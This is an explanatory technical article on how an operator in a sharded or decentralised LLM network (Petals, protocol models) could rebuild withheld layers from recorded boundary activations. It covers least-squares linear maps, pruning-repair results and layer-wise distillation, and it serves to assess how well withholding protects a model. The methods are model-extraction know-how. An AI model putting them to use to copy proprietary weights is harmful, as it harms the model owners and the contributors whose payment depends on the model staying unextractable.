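# Reconstructing the missing layers of a sharded neural network from the activations at its boundaries

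## What an operator sees in a sharded model

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. Most of the model is a stack of layers that have the same design but different weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The largest models do not fit in the memory of a single ordinary machine, so engineers divide the stack among several, which is called sharding. When the machines are far apart, engineers usually use pipeline sharding, in which each machine holds a run of consecutive layers, called a pipeline stage, and sends its results to the next machine.

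An operator who runs one or two stages has only part of the model, but also handles activations, the vectors that pass between stages, one per token. Some of these vectors are the inputs and outputs of layers the operator lacks, so a large enough collection can serve as training data for a replacement. How well withholding layers protects the owner depends on how good such a replacement can be and how hard it is to fit.

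### Inside the withheld block

*Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced the transformer, which almost all current language models use. Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. Attention moves information between tokens. It multiplies each token's vector by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It then scores each pair of tokens by multiplying one's query with the other's key, and gives each token a sum of values weighted by those scores. Text-generating models mask out later positions, so token 50 draws only on tokens 1 to 50. The feed-forward part expands each token's vector separately, applies a simple nonlinear function and projects the result back to the original length. This length, called the hidden dimension or d, is 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B and 14,336 in BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion weights.

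Neither part replaces the vector it receives. Yang, Watson and colleagues (2025), in *The Transformer Cookbook*, write a layer as two additions, with z for the incoming vectors:

c = z + attention(z)

z′ = c + feedforward(c)

These additions are called residual connections, and the running vector they build up from layer to layer is the residual stream. According to the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), residual connections let gradients, the signals that drive training, flow more easily, and help a layer pass its input through unchanged where that is useful. Real layers also normalise vectors, rescaling them to keep the numbers stable. Llama models use RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries and multiplies each entry by a learned weight.

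Now take the withheld block, the consecutive layers whose weights the operator does not have. Write X_in for the vectors that enter it and X_out for those that leave. If the block has k layers, then

X_out = X_in + Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₖ

where each Δ is everything that one layer adds to the stream. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) has the same decomposition for a whole model: the starting embedding plus the contribution of every layer. Each update depends on the stream as the earlier layers left it, and someone at the boundaries gets only the total.

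The equation is exact only if normalisation comes before the attention and feed-forward parts, on the side branch, as in Llama. The original transformer normalised after each addition, an order that *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (2020) calls Post-LN. In that order, every layer rescales the stream itself, so X_in does not pass through unchanged.

Because each layer adds its update to the stream, a reconstruction error is more informative as a fraction of X_out − X_in than as a fraction of X_out. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) reports that the average size of one layer's update, relative to the stream after it, is 0.54 in a 12-layer model, between 0.29 and 0.37 in models of 32 to 40 layers, and 0.18 in a 64-layer model. If someone deletes a typical layer of the 64-layer model and passes its input straight through, the error is roughly 18 per cent of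 the output's length, or about 3 per cent of its squared length, even though none of the layer has been reconstructed.

### Petals, a network of strangers' machines

*Petals* (Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2022) describes a public network in which volunteers jointly run BLOOM-176B on consumer graphics cards. The model takes 352 GB at 16 bits per weight, so it needs 44 machines with 8 GB each, or 22 with 8-bit weights. In a test with 14 servers across Europe and North America, the network produced a little under one token per second.

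The user's machine, the client, keeps the table that turns tokens into vectors and the matrix that turns final vectors into output probabilities. In BLOOM these make up less than 3 per cent of the weights. Servers hold the rest. To generate a token, the client looks up a vector and sends it to the first server, which runs its layers and returns the result. The client stores that result and forwards it to the next server, repeating this until the last server returns the final vector, from which the client computes probabilities and picks a token. Results pass through the client for reliability, so that if a server drops out, the client can replay the stored inputs to a substitute. *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* (Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues, 2023) also describes a faster variant in which each server sends its output to the client and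 the next server at the same time. In both versions the client receives the activations at every boundary in the model.

*Optimizing Resource Allocation for Geographically-Distributed Inference by Large Language Models* (Sun, He et al., 2025) contrasts the hub-and-spoke pattern of Petals with a data-centre system, vLLM with Ray Serve, in which neighbouring servers pass activations directly to each other. Each server there still handles its own input and output, but the user need not receive any activations. *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) lists several systems of this kind, including EdgeShard and exo, and finds that they aim for speed and efficient resource use, not primarily privacy.

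The records are small enough to fit on a laptop. A BLOOM vector takes 28 KiB at 16 bits per entry, and Petals compresses it to about half that before sending, so the entering and leaving vectors for a million tokens would take up roughly 29 GB. The compression also rounds the numbers, so a recorded activation differs slightly from the one the server computed.

### Why anyone would withhold layers

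Petals split the models it served only to save memory, and anyone could already download their weights. But a company whose weights are its product has a reason to keep them secret. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) cites the cost of training, of finding a good design and of collecting data as reasons why owners guard their models.

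Decentralised training adds a less familiar motive. Long (2024) argues in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* that large numbers of people could train frontier models together over the internet, but only if they were paid. The volunteer project Folding@home peaked at 1.2 exaFLOPS, a measure of computing speed, while Meta alone planned to buy chips providing around 350 exaFLOPS by the end of 2024. Bitcoin mining, which pays, draws around 17 gigawatts, about seventy times what Meta's chips would draw. Long therefore proposes paying contributors with credentials in proportion to the computing they supply. Holders can use the credentials to run the model or transfer them to someone else.

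The credentials have value only if the model can't be used without them. Running a model on one well-tuned cluster is cheaper than running it across scattered machines, so a participant who assembled the full weights could undercut the network, and contributors would have no reason to join. Long concludes that the model must be "unextractable", meaning that no participant or group can obtain a usable copy with less compute than training it from scratch would take. That amount of compute is the benchmark for every reconstruction method.

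This standard may be stricter than the economics requires. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scheme that keeps changing the form of the activations at stage boundaries. It suggests that even a tenth of the compute needed to train from scratch would be out of reach for individual attackers and coalitions. But it puts the cost of training large models in the hundreds of millions of dollars, and a well-funded competitor could afford a tenth of that. Withholding also creates what Long calls the "No-Off Problem", in which no single party can switch off a model that nobody holds in full.

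### Which pairs each kind of access gives

A paired sample consists of the entering and leaving vectors for the same token in the same forward pass (one run of the input through the model). The samples an operator can collect depend on its position in the model.

An operator is best placed to reconstruct a withheld block when it runs the stages immediately before and after it. The earlier stage sends out X_in, the later stage takes in X_out, and every token that passes through both gives a complete pair. A Petals client can see such pairs for every stage without running any layers. In a network that assigns stages at random, as Long and colleagues assume, an operator could gradually collect stages by leaving and rejoining under new identities until only a few are missing. Replicas reduce the number of pairs the operator sees. If each stage has ten copies, the operator runs one copy on each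 side of the block, and requests pick copies independently at random, then one request in a hundred passes through both.

Because of attention, X_out for token 50 depends on X_in for all of the first 50 tokens, not just token 50. An operator who wants to reproduce the block's attention therefore needs whole sequences in order. Shuffled (X_in, X_out) pairs are enough only for a replacement that processes each token separately.

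An operator on one side of the block has either X_in or X_out, but not the pair. If it has only X_out, it can compute X_in as long as it knows the text and has the weights of every layer before the block. If it isn't given the text, it may be able to recover it from the activations. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how an eavesdropper can train a small decoder to turn intercepted activations back into the user's words, or use linear regression to align the activations with those of a public model. Without the earlier layers' weights, the operator can still pair the recovered text with the activations it observes, but those pairs cover a longer unknown stretch, from the first layer to the point of observation.

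If the withheld block is the first in the model, its input is a token sequence, and each pair consists of that sequence and X_out. An operator with the embedding table can look up X_in directly. If the table is missing too, the operator must also recover it. BLOOM's table has about 3.6 billion entries, a row of 14,336 numbers for each of 250,880 tokens, and a sample gives direct information only about the rows for tokens that occur in it.

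At the other end, the model outputs a set of probabilities. An operator who has all of them and the output matrix can solve for the final vector, because the logarithms of the probabilities are linear in that vector, up to a shared constant. For BLOOM, this means solving 250,880 equations in 14,336 unknowns. The solution is the vector after the last normalisation, so its original scale is lost. A service that returns only the chosen token gives the operator far less information.

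In all these positions, it matters whether the operator only records traffic or can also choose inputs. Recording gives pairs for whatever other people happen to type, while a user can pick the text. A Petals client can also send a server any vectors it likes and, as Borzunov and colleagues note, can ask for only part of the server's run of layers, so a seven-layer block could become seven one-layer problems. For fine-tuning, Petals servers also return gradients, which show how a chosen combination of a block's outputs would change with each entry of its input. A server in the middle of a stranger's request can't change X_in without spoiling the answer.

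### What counts as success

"Reconstructing the model" could mean recovering the original weights, matching the original's behaviour on ordinary inputs, or getting similar benchmark scores. These goals differ greatly in difficulty.

Input-output behaviour alone cannot determine a network's original weights. Jagielski and colleagues give a simple reason for networks built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Doubling all the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it doesn't change what the network computes, and neither does reordering the units. The most anyone can recover is therefore one of many equivalent networks, and even that can be infeasible in the worst case. Jagielski and colleagues construct networks 3k units wide that take on the order of pᵏ queries to identify, where p is the number of values each input can take. With 256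 values and a width of 30, that is about 10²⁴ queries. Trained networks need not resemble these constructions, and exact recovery does work in some settings.

Jagielski and colleagues use "fidelity" to mean how closely a copy matches the original's behaviour on ordinary inputs. A faithful copy repeats the original's mistakes, while a copy that meets only their "task accuracy" goal can score as well but make different ones. The two goals differ even when the attacker has all the training data and training settings. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites a study in which the best copy made under those conditions reached a fidelity of only 93.4 per cent.

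Someone who wants to study the original's weaknesses needs a faithful copy, but someone who wants to sell access to a comparable model only needs to match its scores. Matching scores is also the test that matters to contributors to a decentralised model. Long and colleagues treat a copy as equivalent if its performance is within a set tolerance of the original's, for example 0.5 points of perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. A protection fails economically if it makes the original weights unrecoverable but still lets someone match the scores cheaply.

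### From whole-model training to a local regression

An operator that has every layer except the withheld block, but has recorded no activations, can put an untrained block in the gap, freeze the rest and train on text. Long and colleagues list this among the possible attacks. Each training step runs the text through the entire model, compares the prediction with the actual next token, and sends the error back through all the later layers to the new block.

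Paired samples remove the rest of the model from the problem. The operator picks a replacement g and adjusts its weights to make

‖g(X_in) − X_out‖²

as small as possible on average over the recorded tokens. This is layer-wise regression. It is ordinary curve fitting with d numbers in and d numbers out, plus the earlier tokens' vectors if g includes attention. No other layer has to run, or even be in the operator's possession, until it is time to use the finished model.

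Local regression takes modestly less compute per token than whole-model training. Borzunov and colleagues ran one experiment on a smaller BLOOM model, with 30 layers in stages of 8, 7, 8 and 7. Running a layer forward, passing the error back through it and computing its weight changes each count as one unit of compute. If the second stage is missing and its replacement has the same architecture, whole-model training takes 30 units to run forward, 15 to bring the error back through the last two stages and 14 within the new block, for a total of 59. Local regression takes 21, a little over a third as much.

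The larger gain probably comes from the amount of information each token provides. Ordinary text supplies one correct answer per token, and the training signal from that answer passes through 15 other layers before it reaches the missing block. A paired sample in the same model supplies 4,096 target numbers for the block's output itself. The advantage is less than 4,096-fold because those numbers contain overlapping information. Squared error also weights every entry of X_out equally, although the later layers may amplify some small errors and suppress some large ones.

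## Replacing the missing layers with one linear map

The simplest replacement for a withheld block is a d × d matrix W that maps each vector entering the block to an estimate of the vector leaving it. Researchers have studied such matrices mainly for pruning, in which they delete layers from a model they already have to make it smaller and faster, then insert a matrix to compensate for the loss. An operator who never had the layers can calculate W the same way, because the calculation needs only the vectors at the two boundaries.

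### The least-squares fit

Suppose the operator has recorded n tokens. Stack the entering vectors as the rows of an n × d matrix X_in, and the leaving vectors, in the same order, as the rows of X_out. The operator wants the W that minimises

‖X_in W − X_out‖²

which is the sum of the squared differences over all tokens and coordinates. Yun, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Ghosted Layers*, write W as I + M, where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. The error then becomes

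‖X_in M − Δ‖², with Δ = X_out − X_in

so M has to predict only what the block adds to the residual stream.

Each column of M produces one coordinate of the predicted change and has no effect on the others. The problem therefore splits into d separate regressions with the same inputs. For a column m of M and the matching column δ of Δ, the gradient of the squared error is 2X_inᵀ(X_in m − δ), where ᵀ means swapping rows and columns. Setting this to zero for every column gives the normal equations:

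X_inᵀX_in M = X_inᵀΔ

If X_inᵀX_in has an inverse, the solution is M = (X_inᵀX_in)⁻¹X_inᵀΔ. There is no training loop and no learning rate to choose.

The inverse exists only if the recorded activations cover all d directions, or in other words if X_in has rank d. When they don't, many matrices fit equally well, and the pseudo-inverse picks the smallest M among them. It starts from the singular value decomposition X_in = UΣVᵀ. The columns of V are perpendicular directions in activation space, and each singular value σ on the diagonal of Σ measures how far the recorded activations extend along one of them. The solution is

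M = VΣ⁺UᵀΔ

where Σ⁺ has 1/σ in place of each σ, or zero if σ is negligible. Ridge regression instead adds a penalty ε‖M‖² to the error, which gives

M = (X_inᵀX_in + εI)⁻¹X_inᵀΔ

This inverse exists for any positive ε, and as ε shrinks the answer approaches the pseudo-inverse solution.

Writing W as I + M matters most when the data are incomplete. Both methods keep M small, so the replacement barely changes the vector along directions that the recordings don't cover. If the operator applied these methods to W directly, they would shrink the vector towards zero along those directions and erase part of the residual stream.

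### An example by hand

Take d = 2 and three recorded tokens:

| Entering vector | Leaving vector | Change |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0.3) | (0, 0.3) |
| (0, 1) | (−0.3, 1) | (−0.3, 0) |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1.6) | (0, 0.6) |

Here X_inᵀX_in has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), and its inverse is 1/3 times the matrix with rows (2, −1) and (−1, 2). X_inᵀΔ has rows (0, 0.9) and (−0.3, 0.6). Multiplying the inverse by X_inᵀΔ gives M, with rows (0.1, 0.4) and (−0.2, 0.1). Adding the identity matrix gives W, with rows (1.1, 0.4) and (−0.2, 1.1).

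For the three tokens, W predicts (1.1, 0.4), (−0.2, 1.1) and (0.9, 1.5). Every coordinate is off by 0.1, for a total squared error of 0.06. Passing the vectors through unchanged would give a total squared error of 0.54, so W accounts for 89 per cent of the squared change.

No other matrix would do better on these tokens, because the block isn't linear. A linear map has to change (1, 1) by the sum of its changes to (1, 0) and (0, 1). In the recordings, that sum is (−0.3, 0.3), but the recorded change to (1, 1) is (0, 0.6).

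### Counting equations

In Llama 3.1 8B, d is 4,096, so each output coordinate has 4,096 unknowns, and each token gives one equation for them. Yun and colleagues fitted their matrix to 32 sequences of 2,048 tokens, which gives 65,536 equations, or 16 per unknown.

M has 16.8 million entries, but each token supplies one equation for each of the 4,096 coordinates, so the operator needs fewer tokens than entries. In *ReplaceMe*, Shopkhoev, Ali and colleagues (2025) recommend about d² tokens for a reliable estimate, which for Llama 3 8B means around 16,000 samples of 1,024 tokens. That would be 4,096 equations per unknown, far more than least squares normally requires. In their own benchmarks, accuracy was already stable with 1,000 samples.

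The fitted map is less accurate on new tokens when the sample is small. For independent, normally distributed data, its squared error exceeds that of the best possible linear map by a fraction of about d/(n − d), or 7 per cent at 16 equations per unknown. The real excess is probably larger because tokens from the same passage resemble each other. Yun and colleagues found that halving the data to 16 sequences lowered average benchmark accuracy from 60.01 to 59.31 per cent, while quadrupling it to 128 sequences raised accuracy only to 60.04. Perplexity was more sensitive, falling from an average of 30.2 over three text collections with 16 sequences to 27.8 with 32 and 25.9 with 128.

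### Nearly parallel activations

Many equations help little if they are nearly identical. Suppose an operator records only the vectors (1, 0) and (1, 0.01), and one coordinate of the change is 0.30 for both. The two coefficients for that coordinate are then 0.3 and 0. If rounding turns the second 0.30 into 0.31, they become 0.3 and 1. Both pairs of coefficients fit their recordings perfectly, but the predicted change for a new token at (0, 1) goes from 0 to 1. On the rounded data, ridge regression with ε = 0.01 reduces the second coefficient to about 0.006.

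The pseudo-inverse divides by each singular value, so it magnifies noise along directions in which the activations barely vary. The condition number, the ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest, measures this risk. Multiplying X_inᵀ by X_in squares the condition number, which makes rounding errors in the calculation more harmful. Yun and colleagues use 64-bit numbers for this step.

Language models produce activations of this awkward kind. *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk et al., 2024) cites earlier findings that the vectors in text-generating models cluster around a few directions, especially in the middle layers. A few special tokens, such as delimiters and the marker that opens a text, also have enormous activations, with values above 1,000 according to *A Simple Linear Patch Revives Layer-Pruned Large Language Models* (Chen, Bai et al., 2025).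 A handful of these tokens can outweigh thousands of ordinary ones in a sum of squares.

Even so, the published fits are stable under different regularisation. Yun and colleagues computed the linear map M once with the pseudo-inverse, discarding singular values below a millionth of the largest, and once with a ridge penalty of 10⁻⁶. The repaired models scored 60.00 and 60.01 per cent, with the same average perplexity. When Shopkhoev and colleagues raised the ridge penalty from 0.1 to 1,000, accuracy changed by only a tenth of a point.

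Both groups recorded activations directly inside their own copy of a model, but an operator in a network like Petals receives compressed activations. The rounding does the most harm along the weakest directions, so the operator would probably need a stronger ridge penalty or need to ignore more of the small singular values.

### What the map recovers

Yun and colleagues chose which layers to delete with LLM-Streamline, a method that finds the run of consecutive layers whose input and output vectors have the highest cosine similarity, meaning they point in the most similar directions. They used 128 sequences of web text to choose the layers and 32 to fit the matrix, then tested the model on nine multiple-choice benchmarks of common-sense reasoning and reading.

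Llama 3.1 8B averaged 67.77 per cent on nine benchmarks when intact and 42.60 per cent without 7 of its 32 layers. The matrix raised the score to 60.01, recovering 17.41 of the 25.17 lost points, or 69 per cent. With 11 layers gone, it raised the score from 44.68 to 53.92, recovering 40 per cent of the loss. Before the matrix was added, the model scored slightly higher without 11 layers than without 7 because both scores were close to guessing. Five of the benchmarks offer four options and four offer two, so random guessing would average about 36 per cent.

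Results for other models vary widely:

| Model | Layers cut | Intact | Cut | Repaired | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 of 32 | 67.77 | 42.60 | 60.01 | 69% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 of 32 | 67.77 | 44.68 | 53.92 | 40% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 7 of 32 | 63.87 | 48.01 | 57.80 | 62% |
| Llama 2 7B | 7 of 32 | 64.11 | 51.51 | 53.82 | 18% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 7 of 32 | 68.29 | 59.84 | 59.95 | 1% |
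| Qwen3 14B | 13 of 40 | 71.22 | 42.71 | 44.80 | 7% |

The share recovered depends heavily on how badly the deletion damaged the model. In OLMo 2 the deletion did little harm and the matrix added almost nothing, yet the result is about as accurate as the repaired Llama 3.1. When Yun and colleagues used another method, ShortGPT, to choose which seven layers of Llama 3.1 8B to delete, the cut model scored 57.10 and the repaired one 60.45. The final score is about the same as with LLM-Streamline, but the share recovered is 31 per cent instead of 69. The final score is more useful for judging protection, because an operator with a gap in the model doesn't care how badly it would run with the gap left open.

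The Qwen3 result is the most encouraging for an owner because, with about a third of the layers missing, the repaired model still scored 26 points below the original.

The repaired model is further from the original in perplexity than in accuracy. The intact Llama 3.1 8B had an average perplexity of 8.5, compared with 2,398 for the model without seven layers and 27.8 for the repaired model. With 11 layers missing, the repaired model reached 74.0. Long and colleagues gave half a point as an example of how much two models could differ and still be treated as equivalent.

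Some of that gap arises because the matrix was fitted to the activations rather than to the model's final output. In a further test, Yun and colleagues trained only the matrix, on 5,000 sequences, to make the repaired model's output probabilities match the original's. Perplexity fell to 17.1, but accuracy rose only to 61.79. An operator would need the rest of the model and the original's output probabilities to do this.

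The matrix also has only 17 million weights, while the seven layers it replaces in Llama 3.1 8B have about 1.5 billion. It acts on each token's vector separately, so it can't reproduce the deleted layers' attention. Someone who prunes a model wants it small, but an operator rebuilding one can use a larger, nonlinear replacement trained on the same recordings.

### ReplaceMe

ReplaceMe applies least squares to a different input. In the last layer before the gap, let Y be the residual stream after attention, and F the feed-forward output that the layer would normally add to it. Shopkhoev and colleagues look for the matrix T that minimises

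‖F T + Y − X_out‖²

so T has to supply the whole missing change by altering F, while Y passes through as it is. They can then multiply T into the last weight matrix of the feed-forward part, and the repaired model has no extra weights.

That saving matters little to an operator. F and Y exist only inside the layer before the gap, so an operator who runs that layer can record them, but a Petals client can't, because the client sees only what passes between servers.

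The full boundary vector is also the better input. When Shopkhoev and colleagues removed a quarter of Llama 3 8B, a separate matrix acting on the full vector gave 64.0 per cent accuracy and a perplexity of 13.5, against 63.4 per cent and 15.9 for the version that uses F. Yun and colleagues compared the two on Llama 3.1 8B. With 7 layers missing, the difference in accuracy was negligible (60.01 per cent against 59.68), and they report no error bars. With 11 missing, the full vector gave 53.92 per cent and a perplexity of 74, against 51.58 per cent and 204 for F.

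The two groups disagree about which error to minimise. Besides squared error, Shopkhoev and colleagues tried cosine distance, which penalises errors in direction but not in length. Minimising it has no closed-form solution, so they used Adam, an optimiser that improves the matrix in small steps. With a quarter of Llama 3 8B Instruct removed, the cosine version scored 63.4 per cent with a perplexity of 15.9, while least squares scored 62.4 per cent with a perplexity of 21.2. One plausible reason is that cosine distance gives every token the same weight, so tokens with enormous activations can't dominate the fit.

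Yun and colleagues found the opposite on Llama 3.1 8B, where their cosine version of ReplaceMe scored 49.75 per cent, ten points below the least-squares version. They used 128 sequences, whereas Shopkhoev and colleagues typically used 8,000 samples. Adam makes ten passes over the data in both cases, so it takes far fewer steps on the smaller set and may have stopped well short of the best matrix. But Shopkhoev and colleagues' cosine version kept its accuracy with 1,000 samples, so the amount of data may not fully explain the gap. Least squares reaches its optimum in one calculation, which makes it the safer choice for an operator with few recordings.

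The type of text used to fit the map also affects the result. When Shopkhoev and colleagues fitted the least-squares version to ordinary web pages, the repaired Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 56 per cent. Fitting it to instructions with answers raised the score to 62 per cent. Replacing those answers with the model's own gave 61 per cent but the lowest perplexity, 13.6, compared with 21.2 for the original answers and 26.7 for web pages. Yun and colleagues found that switching between two collections changed results by at most 1.09 points, but both collections were plain prose. An operator who records live traffic gets real users' prompts and the model's own replies, which are similar to the text that worked best in these tests.

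Larger models kept more of their original score after the replacement. With a quarter of the model removed, ReplaceMe kept 88 per cent of the score in a Llama model with 1 billion weights, 92 per cent with 8 billion and 97 per cent with 70 billion. The 70-billion model still kept 91 per cent with three-eighths removed. In a separate test, average accuracy on six benchmarks fell from 64.6 per cent with an eighth of the model removed to 51 per cent with three-eighths removed and 38.6 per cent with half removed, close to the roughly 37.5 per cent expected from guessing.

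### LinearPatch and symmetric matrices

LinearPatch, by Chen and colleagues, restricts the matrix to the form HDHᵀ. H is a fixed rotation that spreads each outlier over all coordinates, D scales each rotated coordinate by its own factor, and Hᵀ rotates the result back. Each factor is the coordinate's average size after the deleted layers divided by its average size before them. The patch therefore has only 4,096 adjustable numbers when d is 4,096.

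A matrix of this form is always symmetric, so input coordinate 1 must affect output coordinate 2 as much as input coordinate 2 affects output coordinate 1. In the worked example, the corresponding matrix entries were 0.4 and −0.2. The best symmetric matrix for that example leaves a squared error of 0.33, compared with 0.06 for the unrestricted matrix.

Chen and colleagues report that LinearPatch kept 94 per cent of Llama 3 8B's question-answering performance after they removed five of its 32 layers. With seven layers missing from Llama 3.1 8B, Yun and colleagues measured 53.27 per cent for LinearPatch and 60.01 per cent for their unrestricted matrix M. Keeping only the symmetric part of the fitted M lowered the score to 57.24 per cent. This probably understates what a symmetric matrix can do, because they did not fit a new one under that restriction. In the worked example, the same shortcut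 leaves an error of 0.42, compared with 0.33 for a symmetric matrix fitted directly.

Symmetry therefore explains less than half of LinearPatch's disadvantage in that test. The rest is probably because LinearPatch has so few adjustable numbers and sets them by a simple ratio. Training LinearPatch on the original model's outputs, which lifts the symmetry restriction, raised it to 60.75 per cent, about a point behind Yun and colleagues' matrix after the same training.

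### Why near-linear layers are still hard to replace

In 2024, Razzhigaev and colleagues published work that supported the idea that a matrix could stand in for whole layers. They took the vectors before and after each layer, centred them, scaled each set to a total squared length of 1, and found the matrix that best maps the first set to the second. Their linearity score is 1 minus the remaining squared error. It was close to 1 for the layers of every text-generating model they tested, including GPT, Llama, OPT and BLOOM models, and their headline figure was 0.99.

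For a typical layer of a 64-layer model, passing the input straight through would already score roughly 0.97, so a score of 0.99 would not mean that a matrix had recovered almost everything the layer does. If the best matrix for such a layer scored 0.99, the missing 1 per cent would be about a third of the layer's own contribution. Similarly, Razzhigaev and colleagues found that linearity dropped significantly when they subtracted the incoming vector and scored only the change.

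The score is also an average, and for some layers of OPT-1.3B, a few tokens had errors far larger than the rest. Razzhigaev and colleagues suggest that rare features on a few tokens strongly influence the model's behaviour. They add that a series of nearly linear layers can together be nonlinear, so a high score for each layer doesn't guarantee a high score for the whole block.

Fitting a linear map to each layer separately, as a Petals client could, does not help either. The product of seven matrices is a single matrix, and least squares has already found the single matrix with the smallest error on the recordings. Access to the boundaries between individual layers is useful only if the replacements are nonlinear.

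### Pruning studies remove the easiest layers

All of these recovery figures are biased toward layers that are easy to replace, because people who prune models look for the layers they can best do without. They use cosine similarity to find the blocks that change the direction of the vectors least. An owner who withholds layers for protection can choose any block, including the one that is hardest to replace.

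Shopkhoev and colleagues tested how much the position of the gap matters by moving an eight-layer gap through Llama 3 8B from the first layer onwards and fitting a new matrix at each position. Even with the matrix in place, accuracy fell as the vectors entering and leaving the gap became less similar in direction. The absolute size of the change between those vectors predicted accuracy poorly. Blocks with small changes were often among the most damaging to remove, perhaps because vectors early in the model are short, so a small change is large relative to their length.

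Deletion experiments suggest which layers an owner might keep. In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed layers from Llama 3.1 8B and scored it in several ways on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. When they compared the probabilities the model gave to the answer options, nearly all the damage came from removing the earliest layers. When the model had to write out its answer, removing middle and later layers also lowered its score. In a task that required looking up a stored value, removing one of the first few layers cut accuracy by as much as 80 percentage points, while removing a later one had almost no effect.

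The first layer may be a special case. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, generally excluded it from their tests of removing single layers because removing it gave such poor results. In three models with 7 to 8 billion weights, they found other layers whose removal sharply reduced scores on grade-school maths problems or programming tasks but hardly affected summarisation. These layers differed from model to model. In Llama, deleting layers near the middle made the model worse at arithmetic as simple as (7 + 5) − 6, even when it only had to produce the first token of the answer.

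A second reason for caution about the recovery figures is that Yun and colleagues' accuracy averages come entirely from multiple-choice tests. Shrestha and colleagues deleted layers from Llama 3.1 8B without replacing them, then retrained all the remaining weights on the original model's own solutions to maths problems. Retraining raised the score on new problems of the same kind from 0.9 to 51.5 per cent, but the intact model scored 79.3 per cent. On multiple-choice tests, a Llama model with a quarter of its layers missing recovered about 90 per cent of its original performance after lighter retraining. A linear map might do better or worse than retraining on the maths problems, but a good multiple-choice average does not show which.

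Deletion experiments are also a limited guide for owners, because a layer that a model can't do without may still be easy to replace. If a layer makes a large change that is close to linear, deleting it would ruin the model, but a single matrix would restore most of its performance. Song and colleagues and Shrestha and colleagues didn't fit a replacement for each layer they removed, so their results don't show which important layers are hard to reconstruct. Shopkhoev and colleagues' moving-gap experiment tests replacement, but only with a linear map. An owner choosing which block to withhold would need to repeat that experiment with the best replacement an operator could realistically train.

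## Training a nonlinear replacement on input and output activations

An operator can train a neural network instead of fitting a matrix, using the same recordings of X_in and X_out. Researchers call this layer-wise distillation (distillation means training one network to imitate another). They mostly use it to shrink or redesign models that they hold in full, so their experiments usually keep more of the original model than an operator would have.

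### The training loop

The operator starts with recorded sequences and a candidate network g. Training repeats four steps:

1. Run g on the recorded input, X_in, for a batch of sequences.
2. Compare the result with the recorded output, X_out, and calculate the loss, a single number that measures the error.
3. Work backwards through g to find how the loss would change with each of its weights.
4. Adjust every weight in g slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

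The backward pass ends at X_in, so training updates only g. The operator holds out some sequences and stops training when the loss on them no longer falls.

The simplest loss is the mean squared error (MSE) over n tokens with d entries each:

MSE = ‖g(X_in) − X_out‖² / (n × d)

Activations in models such as Llama tend to grow from layer to layer, so the same MSE can mean a good fit late in the model and a poor one early on. Bercovich, Ronen and colleagues (2024), in *Puzzle*, trained replacements at many depths at once and divided the error by the size of the target:

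normalised loss = ‖g(X_in) − X_out‖² / ‖X_out‖²

A perfect copy scores 0, and a network that outputs only zeros scores 1. Over a fixed set of recordings the divisor is constant, so the same weights minimise the loss with or without normalisation. Normalising mainly makes it easier to use the same training settings throughout the model.

A low normalised loss can still be misleading, because leaving the input to a typical layer of the 64-layer model described earlier unchanged would already score about 0.03. *Attention Editing* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing only what the attention part adds to the stream. An operator at the boundaries can do something similar by dividing the squared error by ‖X_out − X_in‖², so that a score of 1 means the replacement is no better than leaving the vectors unchanged.

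### Why attention needs whole sequences

A transformer layer has several attention heads, each with its own queries, keys and values. For the token at position t, a head gives each token j up to that position the weight

a_j = exp(q_t · k_j / √d_h) / Σ_s exp(q_t · k_s / √d_h)

where s runs from 1 to t and d_h is the length of the head's vectors. The head's output is the sum of the values v_j, each multiplied by its weight a_j.

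If an operator trains such a layer on isolated tokens, the sum has only one term, so the weight is 1 whatever the query and key are. The loss therefore doesn't depend on the query and key matrices, so their gradients are zero and they stay at their starting values. The value matrix does change, but training fits it to a model in which every token attends only to itself.

Sequences with the beginning missing cause a subtler error. The attention weights over the remaining tokens still add up to 1, although the original block gave some of its attention to the missing tokens. That share can be large because, as Cheng and colleagues note, some early tokens attract disproportionate attention even when they carry little meaning.

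A feed-forward network can train on shuffled tokens, but it always gives the same output for the same input vector. If a vector occurs in two sequences, the block might add 0.4 to one of its coordinates in the first and −0.2 in the second, because the surrounding words differ. The output that minimizes squared error is the average, 0.1, which is wrong by 0.3 both times, and more recordings would not reduce that error. Exact repeats should be rare in the middle of a model, because earlier layers have already mixed context into each vector. A feed-forward network can therefore use that context to predict part of what attention would have added from other tokens.

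### LLM-Streamline

Many of the linear-map experiments used the layer-selection rule from LLM-Streamline, whose second stage trains a small network to replace the deleted layers. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Streamlining Redundant Layers to Compress Large Language Models*, tested the method by removing about a quarter of the weights of Llama 2 7B and 13B. They recorded activations for 30,000 samples of general text and trained on them for 20 epochs with the plain MSE. The samples probably contain around 30 million tokens, since the full collection has 5.49 million samples and about 6 billion tokens. At d = 4,096 and 16 bits per entry, storing the input and output activations for each token would take half a terabyte. Training a transformer layer as the replacement took about five hours on one data-centre graphics card.

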